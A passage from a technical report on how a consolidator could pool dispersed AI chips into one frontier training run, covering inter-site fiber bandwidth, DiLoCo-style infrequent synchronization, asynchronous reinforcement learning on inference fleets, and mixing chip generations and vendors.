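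Smaller batches make the problem worse. With 1.3-second steps, a 2.9-second exchange would stretch the run to at least 220 days, however well communication overlapped with computation. A consolidator with 400 Tb/s links would therefore want the largest batches that training can tolerate, even though they waste some data.

Another option is pipeline parallelism, which places successive layers of the model at different sites. *GeoPipe* (Zhang, 2025) tested this between data centers with Huawei's Ascend chips and cut the share of time that chips sat idle by up to 79%. China has reason to be interested in the method because its sites are smaller.

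Pipelining would save little bandwidth in the reference run. If the model passes 50,000 numbers per token between layers, which is a plausible guess, each link would have to carry about 0.9 petabits in each direction per step, compared with 1.15 petabits for gradients. The traffic is spread through the step, so it is easier to overlap with computation, but losing any one site would stop the whole model.

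### Finding enough fiber

Much of the fiber a consolidator needs may already be in the ground. Companies that dig a trench usually lay far more fiber than they need at first, because the digging costs more than the fiber. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that most American cities still had plenty of unused, or "dark", fiber, and that cables run beside many major roads and railways.

In October 2026, the cloud company WhiteFibre launched a commercial system that joins two data centers 83 km apart over 12 strands of leased dark fiber, with 136 Tb/s of bandwidth and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds (Lagonsin, 2026, *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*). At the same rate per strand, a 400 Tb/s link needs about 35 strands and a 6 Pb/s link about 530. Epoch AI assumes 240 strands for the 6 Pb/s link, so it expects each to carry more than twice as much as WhiteFibre's. Finding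 35 free strands along a whole route seems realistic, but finding 530 may not be.

Microsoft also built its AI network partly from fiber it had acquired years earlier, according to its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the company added more than 120,000 "fiber miles" of new fiber in a year. The industry normally counts each strand separately in fiber miles, and by that count Epoch AI's ring needs about 700,000. Microsoft would need about six years to add that much at the same pace, although the length of the trenches matters more than the number of strands.

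Optical equipment is the tighter limit in late 2026. IEEE ComSoc's *Dell'Oro*, a summary of figures from the market research firm of that name, reports that demand far exceeds supply and that vendors are quoting delivery dates into 2028. A 400 Tb/s ring would need about 23,000 long-distance transceivers at 800 Gb/s each, compared with 345,000 for Epoch AI's version. A government might get 23,000 within months by using rated orders to move ahead of other buyers, or by taking equipment from other networks.

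The times below are rough estimates for the United States.

| Way to get bandwidth | Likely time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Rent capacity that a carrier already has in operation | Days to weeks for a few Tb/s | Far too little capacity for synchronous training |
| Lease dark fiber and install equipment | 3–9 months if the equipment is available | Transceivers and amplifiers, possibly until 2028 |
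| Lay new cable on a long route | 1–3 years | Permits, land rights and digging |

A consolidator who needs results within a few months is therefore mostly limited to routes where a cloud company already has its own fast network.

### Joining rival companies' networks

Those networks mostly connect one company's sites to each other. Linking a Microsoft site to a Google site requires connecting the two companies' networks, either in a shared building or over a new direct fiber link.

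Cloud companies already sell such connections to customers who keep data in several places. *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026) describes 400 Gb/s links that customers can buy in groups of eight, up to about a petabit per second in total. Microsoft planned to offer 400 Gb/s ports in some locations from 2026, including for connections to GPU sites elsewhere. Reaching the minimum of 240 Tb/s would take 600 such ports at each end of a connection. These connections are normally used to move datasets, and Koley and Singh give the example of transferring a petabyte in 0.7 hours over 3.2 Tb/s. The reference run would instead have to exchange 144 terabytes in each direction every few seconds.

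AI data centers usually have one network for traffic among the chips and another for storage and outside connections, so gradients from another company may arrive on the wrong one. Besides providing the ports, engineers would have to give these gradients a fast path to the chips without exposing the rest of either company's systems. The companies would also need the same software for adding up gradients, compatible ways of handling congestion, encryption fast enough for the links, and one team with authority to fix faults on both sides.

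A consolidator could avoid some of this by keeping each company's sites on that company's network and joining the networks at a few points. But every connection in the ring would still have to carry nearly the whole gradient at each step, so even one connection between two companies would need hundreds of terabits per second. Setting one up would probably take three to nine months, as leasing dark fiber does, and longer if the companies did not cooperate.

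## Training with infrequent synchronization between sites

Synchronous training of the reference run needs at least 240 Tb/s on every link between sites, and few pairs of sites have that much. The alternative is to let each site train alone for many steps and combine the results occasionally, which cuts the traffic by a factor of tens or hundreds. The resulting model differs from one trained at a single site, and the main uncertainty is how much worse it is.

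Most current methods descend from DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) reported in *DiLoCo* that eight groups of chips matched synchronous training while communicating 500 times less, on models with at most 400 million parameters. They adapted the idea from federated learning, in which many devices improve a shared model without handing over their data.

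### One round of DiLoCo

A learner is a group of chips that holds a full copy of the model and trains it alone between synchronizations. A large site can hold many copies that synchronize with each other at every step and together act as one learner. Each round has four stages:

1. All learners start from the same parameters, θ.
2. Each learner takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the data, with a standard optimizer such as AdamW. Many tests use H = 30. Learner m finishes with parameters θₘ.
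3. The learners work out how far each has moved, θ − θₘ, and average these changes.
4. A second optimizer, called the outer optimizer, applies the average to θ, and every learner continues from the result.

With M learners, the two update equations are

Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ)

θ_new = θ − η × (Δ + μv), where v = Δ + μ × v_old

Here η is the outer learning rate, and v is a running total in which older changes gradually fade. The momentum μ, usually 0.9, sets how slowly they fade. With η = 1 and μ = 0, the outer optimizer averages the learners' parameters, but Douillard and colleagues got much better models with momentum.

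Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and after 30 steps one learner has moved it to 0.90 and another to 0.94. The changes are 0.10 and 0.06, so Δ, their average, is 0.08. With η = 0.5, μ = 0.9 and no earlier rounds, the parameter moves by 0.5 × (0.08 + 0.072) = 0.076, to 0.924. If the average change in the next round is 0.05, v becomes 0.05 + 0.072 = 0.122, and the parameter moves by 0.5 × (0.05 + 0.110) = 0.080, to 0.844. This is more than the learners' average change of 0.05 because momentum carries over part of the first round's change.

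In general, Δ is not the exact gradient of any function, so theory is of little use in predicting how good the final model will be, and the evidence for DiLoCo comes from experiments.

### Sending one fragment at a time

Basic DiLoCo divides the total traffic by H, but the learners still send everything at once and wait for it to arrive. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated this for a 405-billion-parameter model. Keeping the chips busy 95% of the time required 324 Gb/s with ordinary data parallelism and 34 Gb/s with DiLoCo at H = 100. Synchronizing 100 times less often reduced the required bandwidth only about tenfold.

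*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) introduced a way to avoid most of the waiting. The method divides the parameters into fragments and synchronizes them one at a time, each once every H steps. The learners keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps later. They can also send the changes as 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

Synchronizing every H steps divides the reference run's 240 Tb/s by H. With H = 30, each link needs about 8 Tb/s for 16-bit numbers or 2 Tb/s for 4-bit numbers, and five leased 400 Gb/s lines could carry the latter. If steps last 1.3 seconds instead of 4.8, the 4-bit figure rises to about 7 Tb/s. A carrier might be able to supply that within weeks from capacity it already operates.

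The delay can harm training, because the learners have taken further steps by the time the averaged change arrives. According to *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026), Streaming DiLoCo's developers found negligible harm from delays of up to five steps. Five steps of the reference run take 24 seconds at the largest batch size. A fragment sent over a 2 Tb/s link would arrive after about one step, so the delay could stay well under five steps.

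### A coordinator that does not wait

In both methods, one slow learner still holds up all the others. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) avoids this with a coordinator called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. Each learner trains continuously and reports how many steps and tokens it has completed. When a fragment is due to be synchronized, the syncer waits until a minimum number of learners have reported, which can be just one. It then uses any spare time to include more learners, combines their versions of the fragment and sends out the result.

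The syncer gives more weight to learners that have done more work:

weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

If one learner processes 100 million tokens in ten steps and another processes 50 million in ten steps, the first counts four times as much. This weighting would suit a consolidator whose sites differ greatly in size.

Averaging the changes from many learners also shrinks the update. Google found that the learners' changes point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel out, and the average of 16 changes is only about a quarter as long as each one. Google therefore averages the lengths and directions separately, which keeps the update at full length. With 16 learners and a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5.

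Google also tested the system with mixed chip generations, simulated hardware failures and learners that joined partway through a run.

### What happens to the model's quality

Charles and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of DiLoCo with ordinary data-parallel training. They trained models of up to 2.4 billion parameters with up to eight learners, tuning the settings for each combination, and used the resulting trends to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. All these runs used H = 30 and about 20 tokens per parameter, though the smallest model had fewer tokens. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was with DiLoCo.

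| Parameters | Loss with ordinary training | 2 learners | 4 learners | 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | +0.2% | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

Adding learners makes the model worse, but less so for larger models. Under the scaling law Charles and colleagues fitted for ordinary training, a 1.1% higher loss is equivalent to using about 20% less compute.

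Researchers have not settled why infrequent synchronization harms larger models less. One plausible reason is that larger models train best with lower learning rates, so their parameters change less in 30 steps and the learners' copies stay closer together. The larger models in these tests also trained on more data and with larger batches, which made each learner's gradients less noisy.

Google's later tests fit the second explanation. A 2-billion-parameter model trained by eight learners on 26 billion tokens scored 54.4 on text benchmarks, against 55.1 for ordinary training. With 1.3 trillion tokens, the eight-learner model scored 64.9, against 64.5 for ordinary training. This is encouraging for the reference run, which uses 500 tokens per active parameter. Charles and colleagues also saw no change in the pattern when they trained with up to four learners on up to 320 tokens per parameter.

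Google's main comparison also used eight learners:

| Parameters | Tokens | Text score, ordinary | Text score, Decoupled DiLoCo | Image score, ordinary | Image score, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

Google's description of the results as a match is fair for text, but the image scores were lower at all three sizes. In a longer test, with 5 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, the two methods were about even on both text and images. They were also about even for a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 billion active parameters, which is relevant because the reference model has the same kind of design.

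Doubling the number of learners from 8 to 16 left the 2-billion-parameter model's text score unchanged but lowered its image score from 37.6 to 33.6. Google expects larger models and more training data to reduce this drop.

Besides saving bandwidth, infrequent synchronization can make larger batches practical. In tests by Charles and colleagues, the best batch size grew roughly with the cube root of the number of learners, so eight learners could use batches about twice as large as a single learner could. If this holds at larger scale, the reference run could take fewer, longer steps without wasting as much data.

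### Runs over slow links

The largest completed run with this approach is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers trained it over ordinary internet connections in return for rewards. At most 20 learners took part at once, each with at least eight B200 GPUs. They trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds synchronizing over connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, so the chips were training about 94.5% of the time.

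The learners did this by compressing their changes more than 146-fold with a method called SparseLoCo, introduced in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). Each learner sends only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, as 2-bit numbers, and saves the remainder to add to its next message. Saving the remainder is probably essential, because the loss rose by 32% when Google simply rounded all changes to 2 bits. Rounding to 4 bits raised it by only 0.09%.

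Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which trained on nearly twice as many tokens in a conventional cluster. It scored lower than LLaMA-2-70B on two tests of everyday reasoning, with 80.6% against 84.3% on one and 75.9% against 80.4% on the other. The models also trained on different data, so the comparison shows that the method can produce a competent model but not how much it reduces quality.

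Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DiLoCoX*, trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, on 160 GPUs whose connections they had slowed to 1 Gb/s. Their system processed 357 times as many tokens per second as ordinary training over the same links, but those links are far too slow for ordinary training to be practical. Even *DiLoCoX* used only about 5% of the GPUs' peak arithmetic rate.

DiLoCoX also gives the least reassuring result on quality. After 4,000 steps on a small collection of Wikipedia articles, the loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training. That difference of 0.30 is larger than the 0.24 improvement Charles and colleagues got by going from 2.4 to 10 billion parameters, though Qi and colleagues call it negligible. Compression caused much of the difference, since the loss was 4.02 without it. The run shows that the software can handle a model of this size,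 but it was too short to show much about how good a fully trained model would be.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. The eight learners ran at about the same speed as they did in one data center, and more than 20 times faster than synchronous training over the same links. Google's researchers call the comparison with synchronous training somewhat contrived, because anyone planning a large synchronous run would arrange more bandwidth. The comparison with one data center is more useful to a consolidator because it shows that distance itself hardly slowed training.

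### How far these tests are from the reference run

| Quantity | Largest test | Reference run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in a completed run | 72 billion | 72 trillion, with 4 trillion active | 1,000, or 56 for active parameters |
| Compute in a completed run | 4.8×10^23 FLOP | 4.8×10^28 FLOP | 100,000 |
| Compute in a matched comparison with ordinary training | 3×10^22 FLOP | 4.8×10^28 FLOP | 1.6 million |
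| Learners | 20 | 23 if each site is one learner | About 1 |

The figures for a completed run and the number of learners come from Covenant-72B, and the matched comparison comes from Google's 5-billion-parameter model. The gap in compute between these runs and a consolidated run is enormous, but the number of learners is already about right. A consolidator can keep that number low by using large sites and synchronizing at every step within each one.

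The compute penalty grows with the number of learners. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates from the results of Charles and colleagues that going from one learner to eight multiplies the compute required by 1.5. Extending the same trend gives a factor of six for 10,000 learners and about 1.8 for 23. If each of the roughly 510 copies of the reference model were a separate learner, the factor would be about 3.4.

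These extrapolations assume that the penalty is the same for models of every size. If it keeps shrinking as models grow, the penalty for using 23 learners in the reference run would be much less than a factor of 1.8.

### Each learner must hold the whole model

Synchronizing less often does not reduce how much memory each copy of the model needs, or its need for a fast local network. Each Covenant-72B volunteer provided an eight-GPU server, and a learner in the reference run would need as much memory as about 750 of those servers.

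This rules out single servers, small cloud clusters and inference fleets with weak links between racks, however many chips they have in total. A consolidator with many smaller sites could train a smaller model, because a model with a tenth of the parameters needs a tenth of the memory.

Training could also use pipeline parallelism between sites. Epoch AI reports that the company Pluralis Research compresses the data passing between layers by up to 100 times. Pluralis's largest models have only about 8 billion parameters.

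### Whether the trend will hold

The penalty may be smaller in the reference run than in tests so far, because in most of those tests it shrank as model size and training data increased, and the reference run has far more of both. Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training at frontier scale over the internet is probably feasible. Its main doubt was whether small developers could gather enough chips, which a consolidator would already have. A consolidator's links would also be thousands of times faster than a volunteer's, so it could compress less and synchronize more often.

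However, one prediction based on this trend has already proved wrong. Charles and colleagues fitted a separate scaling law for each number of learners. The laws predicted that four learners would do about 0.4% better than ordinary training at 10 billion parameters, but they did 0.3% worse. The settings for that run were extrapolated instead of tuned, which may explain the error. The same laws predict that eight learners would beat ordinary training by about 4% at 4 trillion parameters, but that prediction is too uncertain to plan around.

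The choice of baseline also makes the method look better. Charles and colleagues found that a single learner with an outer optimizer does better than ordinary training, even though it saves no communication between sites. The momentum step evidently helps by itself, and a developer with one large site could use it too. At 2.4 billion parameters, the loss with eight learners was 1.5% higher than with this stronger baseline, compared with 1.1% higher than with ordinary training.

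Other groups have had less success than Google. Google's researchers acknowledge that in 2025 Acker and colleagues found a version of DiLoCo worse than ordinary training. In *AutoLoCo* (September 2026), the loss was 2.80 with DiLoCo and 2.72 with ordinary training, a gap of nearly 3%. A new method that adjusts how often learners synchronize reduced the gap to 2.2%. These results suggest that quality depends heavily on tuning, which is difficult for a model too large to train twice.

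Researchers are still working on the basic method. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact agreement between learners with approximate agreement, so they spend less time waiting. Kopyshevskiy and colleagues' method, LACCO, keeps two versions of the model and trains one while the other's changes are in transit. This lets communication overlap with all of the training steps and avoids applying out-of-date changes. LACCO did better than other methods with full overlap, but only on models of up to 500 million parameters and with up to 16 learners.

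The lack of large academic tests is not evidence that the method fails at scale, since few universities could afford to run them. The companies that could run a frontier-scale test have commercial reasons to keep the results secret. A consolidator without those results would still be extrapolating across five orders of magnitude in compute.

The risk looks more acceptable when compared with synchronous training, which would take about 150 to 160 days over 400 Tb/s links. Infrequent synchronization would need links of only a few terabits per second, and would reach the same quality in 100 days if there is no compute penalty or 180 days if the penalty is a factor of 1.8. Synchronous training is the safer choice where links of a petabit per second or more already exist. Elsewhere, infrequent synchronization is probably the only practical way to start within weeks.

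A consolidator could also combine the two methods. Sites that share one company's fast network could synchronize at every step and act as a single learner, while the slower links between companies carry only occasional exchanges. This might reduce the number of learners from 23 to fewer than ten, within or close to the range that Charles and colleagues tested.

Before committing to the full run, the consolidator could train two smaller models, one with each method, using about 5×10^26 FLOP each. Together they would use 2% of the reference run's compute, and each would use about 1,000 times as much compute as the Covenant-72B run.

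## Giving inference fleets the work that needs little communication

Each pretraining site must hold a full training copy of the model, even if the sites rarely synchronize, and many inference fleets cannot do that. These fleets can still contribute because a modern training effort includes a lot of inference. The model being trained generates rollouts for reinforcement learning, and models also write synthetic text, grade answers and filter training data. These jobs are independent of one another, so machines with no fast connection between them can share the work.

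### One cycle of asynchronous reinforcement learning

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, chips take turns generating rollouts and training on them. Asynchronous reinforcement learning gives the two jobs to separate groups of chips, which work at the same time:

1. The trainer, a cluster with a fast network, finishes an update and publishes the model's new parameters, also called weights.
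2. Each rollout site downloads the weights and pauses briefly to load them.
3. The site's AI chips attempt tasks, such as fixing a bug, while ordinary processors run any tools the model uses. The site then scores each attempt.
4. The site sends back the text, the score, the probability the model gave each token, and the version of the weights it used.
5. Once the trainer has enough scored rollouts, it updates the model without waiting for unfinished ones.

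### Weights out, text back

A model with a trillion parameters fills about 2 terabytes. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) found that sending a full copy between two Amazon cloud regions takes 87.5 minutes. However, most of that data is unchanged from the previous version.

Rounding leaves most stored weights unchanged after each training step. Rollout sites usually store weights as 16-bit numbers, which can represent only certain values. Near 0.02, for example, these values are about 0.00012 apart. A typical reinforcement learning update moves a weight by about 0.000001, so fewer than one in 100 weights of that size reach the next value in any one step. Jiang and colleagues measured changes in 0.6% to 1.2% of the values per step in six open models, and about 2% in a later test. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) also reports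 that about 99% of values stay the same.

Jiang and colleagues sent only the changes to a trillion-parameter model, which took 150 to 300 seconds even though they deliberately changed 3% to 5% of the values. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, uses a similar method in production. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), each update to a trillion-parameter model compresses to a few gigabytes.

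The same method would work for a model as large as the one in the reference run. Suppose a rollout site has 100,000 H100e and receives new weights every 25 minutes. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 8 trillion FLOP for this model. At 10% utilization, the site generates about 2.5 million tokens per second. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilization ranges for reinforcement learning that include 10%.

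| Traffic on one link | Data each time | Interval | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients in synchronous pretraining | 144 TB each way | 4.8 seconds | 240 Tb/s |
| All the weights, to the site | 144 TB | 25 minutes | 770 Gb/s |
| Changed weights only, to the site | 3.5 TB | 25 minutes | 18 Gb/s |
| Text and probabilities, from the site | 30 GB | 25 minutes | 0.16 Gb/s |
| Record of the experts chosen, from the site | 6 TB | 25 minutes | 32 Gb/s |

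The record of experts is necessary because rounding differences can cause the trainer and the rollout site to route the same token to different experts. Cursor avoids this by sending every routing choice from the rollout site back to the trainer. If each token uses eight experts in each of 100 layers, the record takes about 1.6 kilobytes per token, far more than the text.

One leased 400 Gb/s line could easily carry the changed weights and everything the site sends back. The figure for changed weights is uncertain because no one has published measurements for a model this large. The figure also depends on the small updates typical of reinforcement learning. Pretraining updates are often about 100 times larger, so sending only the changed weights would save little in pretraining.

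### How stale weights harm learning

By the time the trainer uses a rollout, the model has usually changed, so training on it can reward or penalize behavior from an older version that the current model no longer shows. If the two versions differ too much, learning can become unstable or collapse.

The standard correction weights each token by its probability under the current version divided by its probability under the old one. A token whose probability has risen from 10% to 20% therefore counts twice as much. Very large or small ratios make learning noisy, so *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) ignored tokens with ratios outside the range 0.5 to 5. It also discarded any rollout that more than eight versions of the model had helped generate.

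The evidence suggests that short delays do little harm. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rollouts up to four steps old, and its rewards rose as they did in ordinary synchronous training. The effect of longer delays depends more on the training method. When Senghaas and colleagues allowed a delay of eight steps in a test, rewards collapsed with one popular algorithm, so they chose another.

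At 25 minutes per step, a limit of eight versions allows a delay of more than three hours. A few minutes of transfer time therefore matter little, and a slow site can still contribute. Sites can also load new weights mid-rollout, so its later tokens come from a newer version. Senghaas and colleagues found that steps took more than twice as long without this feature.

Errors can also arise without staleness, because training and inference software can calculate noticeably different probabilities even with identical weights. Senghaas and colleagues report that this mismatch can crash a run after several days if developers do not correct for it.

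### Systems in use

The clearest test over ordinary internet connections was the training of INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect. A central cluster trained the model while volunteers around the world generated rollouts on their own machines. Sending out the 62 gigabytes of weights took 14 minutes on average, but the cluster rarely waited because it trained on earlier rollouts in the meantime.

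The system was more successful than the model it produced. INTELLECT-2 scored 78.8% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 76.6% for the model it started from, but its score for following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains mainly to the starting model, which had already undergone a lot of reinforcement learning.

They also developed a way to check that volunteers had used the right model, and the check slowed generation by only about 1%. A government that requisitioned chips from unwilling owners might want similar checks.

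Its successor, INTELLECT-3, has 106 billion parameters and made larger gains. It scored 88.0% on the 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 82.0% for another company's model built on the same base. But Prime Intellect trained it on a single cluster of 512 GPUs, so its results are evidence for asynchronous training but not for training across sites.

Composer 2 is the best evidence that a large model can be trained across distant sites. It has about a trillion parameters, and Cursor generated its rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. These clusters fetched weights from ordinary cloud storage and needed no direct connection to the trainer. The model scored 61.3% on Cursor's own coding test, compared with 36.0% for the open model it started from, although some of this gain came from further pretraining. Several supporting services failed during the run without stopping it.

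*RollArt* (2025) describes a week of reinforcement learning on 3,000 GPUs for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. Those GPUs are a tiny fraction of the chips a consolidator would use.

A consolidator may be able to use inference chips without giving up the revenue from serving customers. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran rollouts on chips that were also answering users' requests, and gave the users priority. With 16 to 64 shared GPUs, training throughput was 1.3 to 3.3 times that of systems limited to their own chips, and the service still met its response-time targets.

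Operators of inference fleets install enough chips for sudden peaks in demand, which leaves spare capacity for other work the rest of the time. When Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real requests, the GPUs used only 18.9% of their computing capacity on average. They used eight GPUs and a small model, so their result is weak evidence of how much capacity is idle in the world's fleets.

Synthetic text is even easier to produce on scattered machines, because the model that generates it doesn't change. Each site downloads the weights once and sends back only text. In July 2025 Prime Intellect released SYNTHETIC-2, a set of four million worked solutions that contributors generated together. At the rate in the example above, 10 million H100e would generate about 2,200 trillion tokens in 100 days, slightly more than the reference run's training set. A smaller model could generate the same amount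 with far fewer chips.

### How much of the work is inference

No leading laboratory publishes how it divides compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning and data generation. The closest figures come from Denain and Wu, who estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, and 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. But their figures for final runs combine pretraining with reinforcement learning.

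Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning's share of training compute has grown. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models, and that later stages of training produced 18 months of improvement. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing article, reports that Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 than its base model had needed for pretraining. Cursor specializes in coding and starts from existing base models, so its split between pretraining and reinforcement learning may not be typical.

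Generating rollouts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning. It took more than 70% of the time in tests by Gao and colleagues, and Senghaas and colleagues used 73% of their GPUs for it. In INTELLECT-2, generating rollouts took at least four times as many FLOP as training on them. Training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, but developers discard many rollouts without training on them, because the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Chips also work less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time.

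A reasonable guess for late 2026 is that pretraining takes 30% to 60% of the chip time for a new frontier model, reinforcement learning 30% to 50%, and data generation and filtering 10% to 20%. If rollouts are 70% to 85% of reinforcement learning, inference accounts for 30% to 60% of the total.

### What limits the use of scattered chips

**Memory.** A rollout site has to hold the whole model, but this takes only about one byte per parameter, compared with about 16 for training. The reference model would fit on six NVL72 racks instead of 100, with a little memory left for the text being generated. The weights alone would fill 900 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, and these would need fast links between servers, so many older inference clusters could not run the reference model. A model one-tenth as large would need about 90 H100s or a single NVL72 rack.

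A few rollouts take much longer than the rest. In tests by Gao and colleagues, three-quarters of rollouts finished within the first 30% of the rollout stage. If the trainer waits for a complete batch, most chips sit idle while the slowest rollouts finish. Asynchronous systems such as *Miles v0.1* (2026) avoid this by training on whichever rollouts have finished.

However, the longest rollouts may be too stale to use. With 25-minute steps and the eight-version limit, a rollout that takes ten hours would always be too old by the time it finished. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a partial solution, which is to record the age of every token so that the trainer does not have to discard a whole rollout because its beginning is old.

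**Ordinary processors.** When a model writes code or uses a browser, it needs an isolated environment to work in. Senghaas and colleagues ran more than 4,000 of these environments at once for 352 rollout GPUs, and aimed to fit 256 on each server. At those ratios, 5 million H100e would need about 220,000 servers. The large cloud companies could probably supply them, but other customers would lose capacity. The software that manages the environments must also respond quickly. With standard tools, Senghaas and colleagues waited up to 2.5 seconds for each command.

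**Useful tasks.** At 10% utilization, 5 million H100e running the reference model would generate about 3 million rollouts of INTELLECT-3's maximum length in each 25-minute step. INTELLECT-3 used 4,096 per step. With 16 attempts per problem, each step would need about 180,000 problems, but INTELLECT-3's mathematics, coding, science and logic sets contain only about 71,000. Cursor never reuses a problem, and a 100-day run that followed the same rule would need about a billion. Longer tasks would reduce this number. No published experiment shows that a model can learn efficiently from millions of rollouts in one step.

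Returns on reinforcement learning may also diminish as compute grows. According to Epoch AI, the philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to improve a model as much as giving it 100 times more compute to answer questions. Epoch AI considers the data too thin for a firm conclusion. INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when its training ended, but that run was a tiny fraction of the scale considered here.

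### How many more chips this brings in

At least half of the world's 40 million operating H100e are probably on sites large enough for pretraining. Perhaps half of the other 20 million are in groups with enough memory and fast enough local links to run a very large model. If so, about 10 million H100e that pretraining could not use, a quarter of the operating stock, could generate rollouts and synthetic data. Anything from 5 million to 15 million is plausible, and the number is higher for smaller models.

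Scattered fleets would probably have enough inference work. If 10 million H100e handled pretraining and updates, and inference took 30% to 60% of all chip time, the project could use another 4 million to 15 million H100e for inference. The work would come in stages, because reinforcement learning normally starts after pretraining. The fleets could first write synthetic text with an older model, then generate rollouts once the new model was ready, but they could not make pretraining finish sooner.

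Reinforcement learning on scattered chips still counts as one training run in the usual sense, because all the rollouts help update a single set of weights and each new version of those weights generates the next rollouts. Denain and Wu include reinforcement learning in a model's final training compute but count synthetic data generation separately. By that standard, a fleet that only generates training text with an older model is not part of the run, though it supports it.

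## Mixing chip generations, vendors and software

A consolidated fleet would contain several generations of chips from at least five makers. Almost any of these chips can produce rollouts, but pretraining is harder to spread across different kinds of chips. Differences in speed, memory and arithmetic each cause problems, and low-level software for one maker's chips does not run on another's.

### How the main chips differ

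The table covers the main chip types in the stock. Most of the Nvidia and AMD figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, but the A100's arithmetic rate and memory come from Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications*. Figures for Google's and Amazon's own chips come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* and AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture*. The Ascend row is approximate because published figures vary. Peak rates are in trillions of FLOP per second and exclude sparsity. The last column shows how many chips of each type have as much memory as the 100 NVL72 racks that hold one training copy of the reference model.

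| Chip | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak | Memory | Chips joined by fast links | Network beyond them, per chip | Chips per training copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | No floating-point mode | 80 GB | 8 | 200 Gb/s | 17,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 8 | 400 Gb/s | 17,000 |
| Nvidia B300, in NVL72 racks | 2,500 | 5,000 | 278 GB | 72 | 800 Gb/s | 5,000 |
| Google Ironwood | 2,307 | 4,614 | 192 GB | 9,216 | 100 Gb/s | 7,000 |
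| Amazon Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | 96 GB | 64 | 200 Gb/s | 14,000 |
| AMD MI300X | 1,307 | 2,615 | 192 GB | 8 | 400 Gb/s | 7,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 780 | No floating-point mode | 128 GB | 384 | About 400 Gb/s | 11,000 |

The B300 represents the Blackwell generation here because it accounted for most of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

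The relative speed of two chips depends on the number format. AWS lists Trainium3 as twice as fast as Trainium2 in 8-bit arithmetic but no faster in 16-bit. Google's previous TPU, the v6e, runs at 918 trillion FLOP/s in both formats, while an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit. A v6e therefore equals 0.93 H100s in a 16-bit run and 0.46 in an 8-bit run.

Published rates are also easy to misread. Nvidia gives the H100's 8-bit rate as 3,958 trillion FLOP/s, which assumes sparsity, and AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* halves Nvidia's figures before comparing them with AMD's own. An engineer who forgot to halve them would give the Nvidia chips twice as much work as they could finish in time.

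Even correct peak rates are a poor guide to real speed. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen spent five months testing AMD's MI300X and found that its specifications did not reflect its actual performance (*MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, 2024). Anyone consolidating compute would therefore have to time each type of chip on the model they intended to train.

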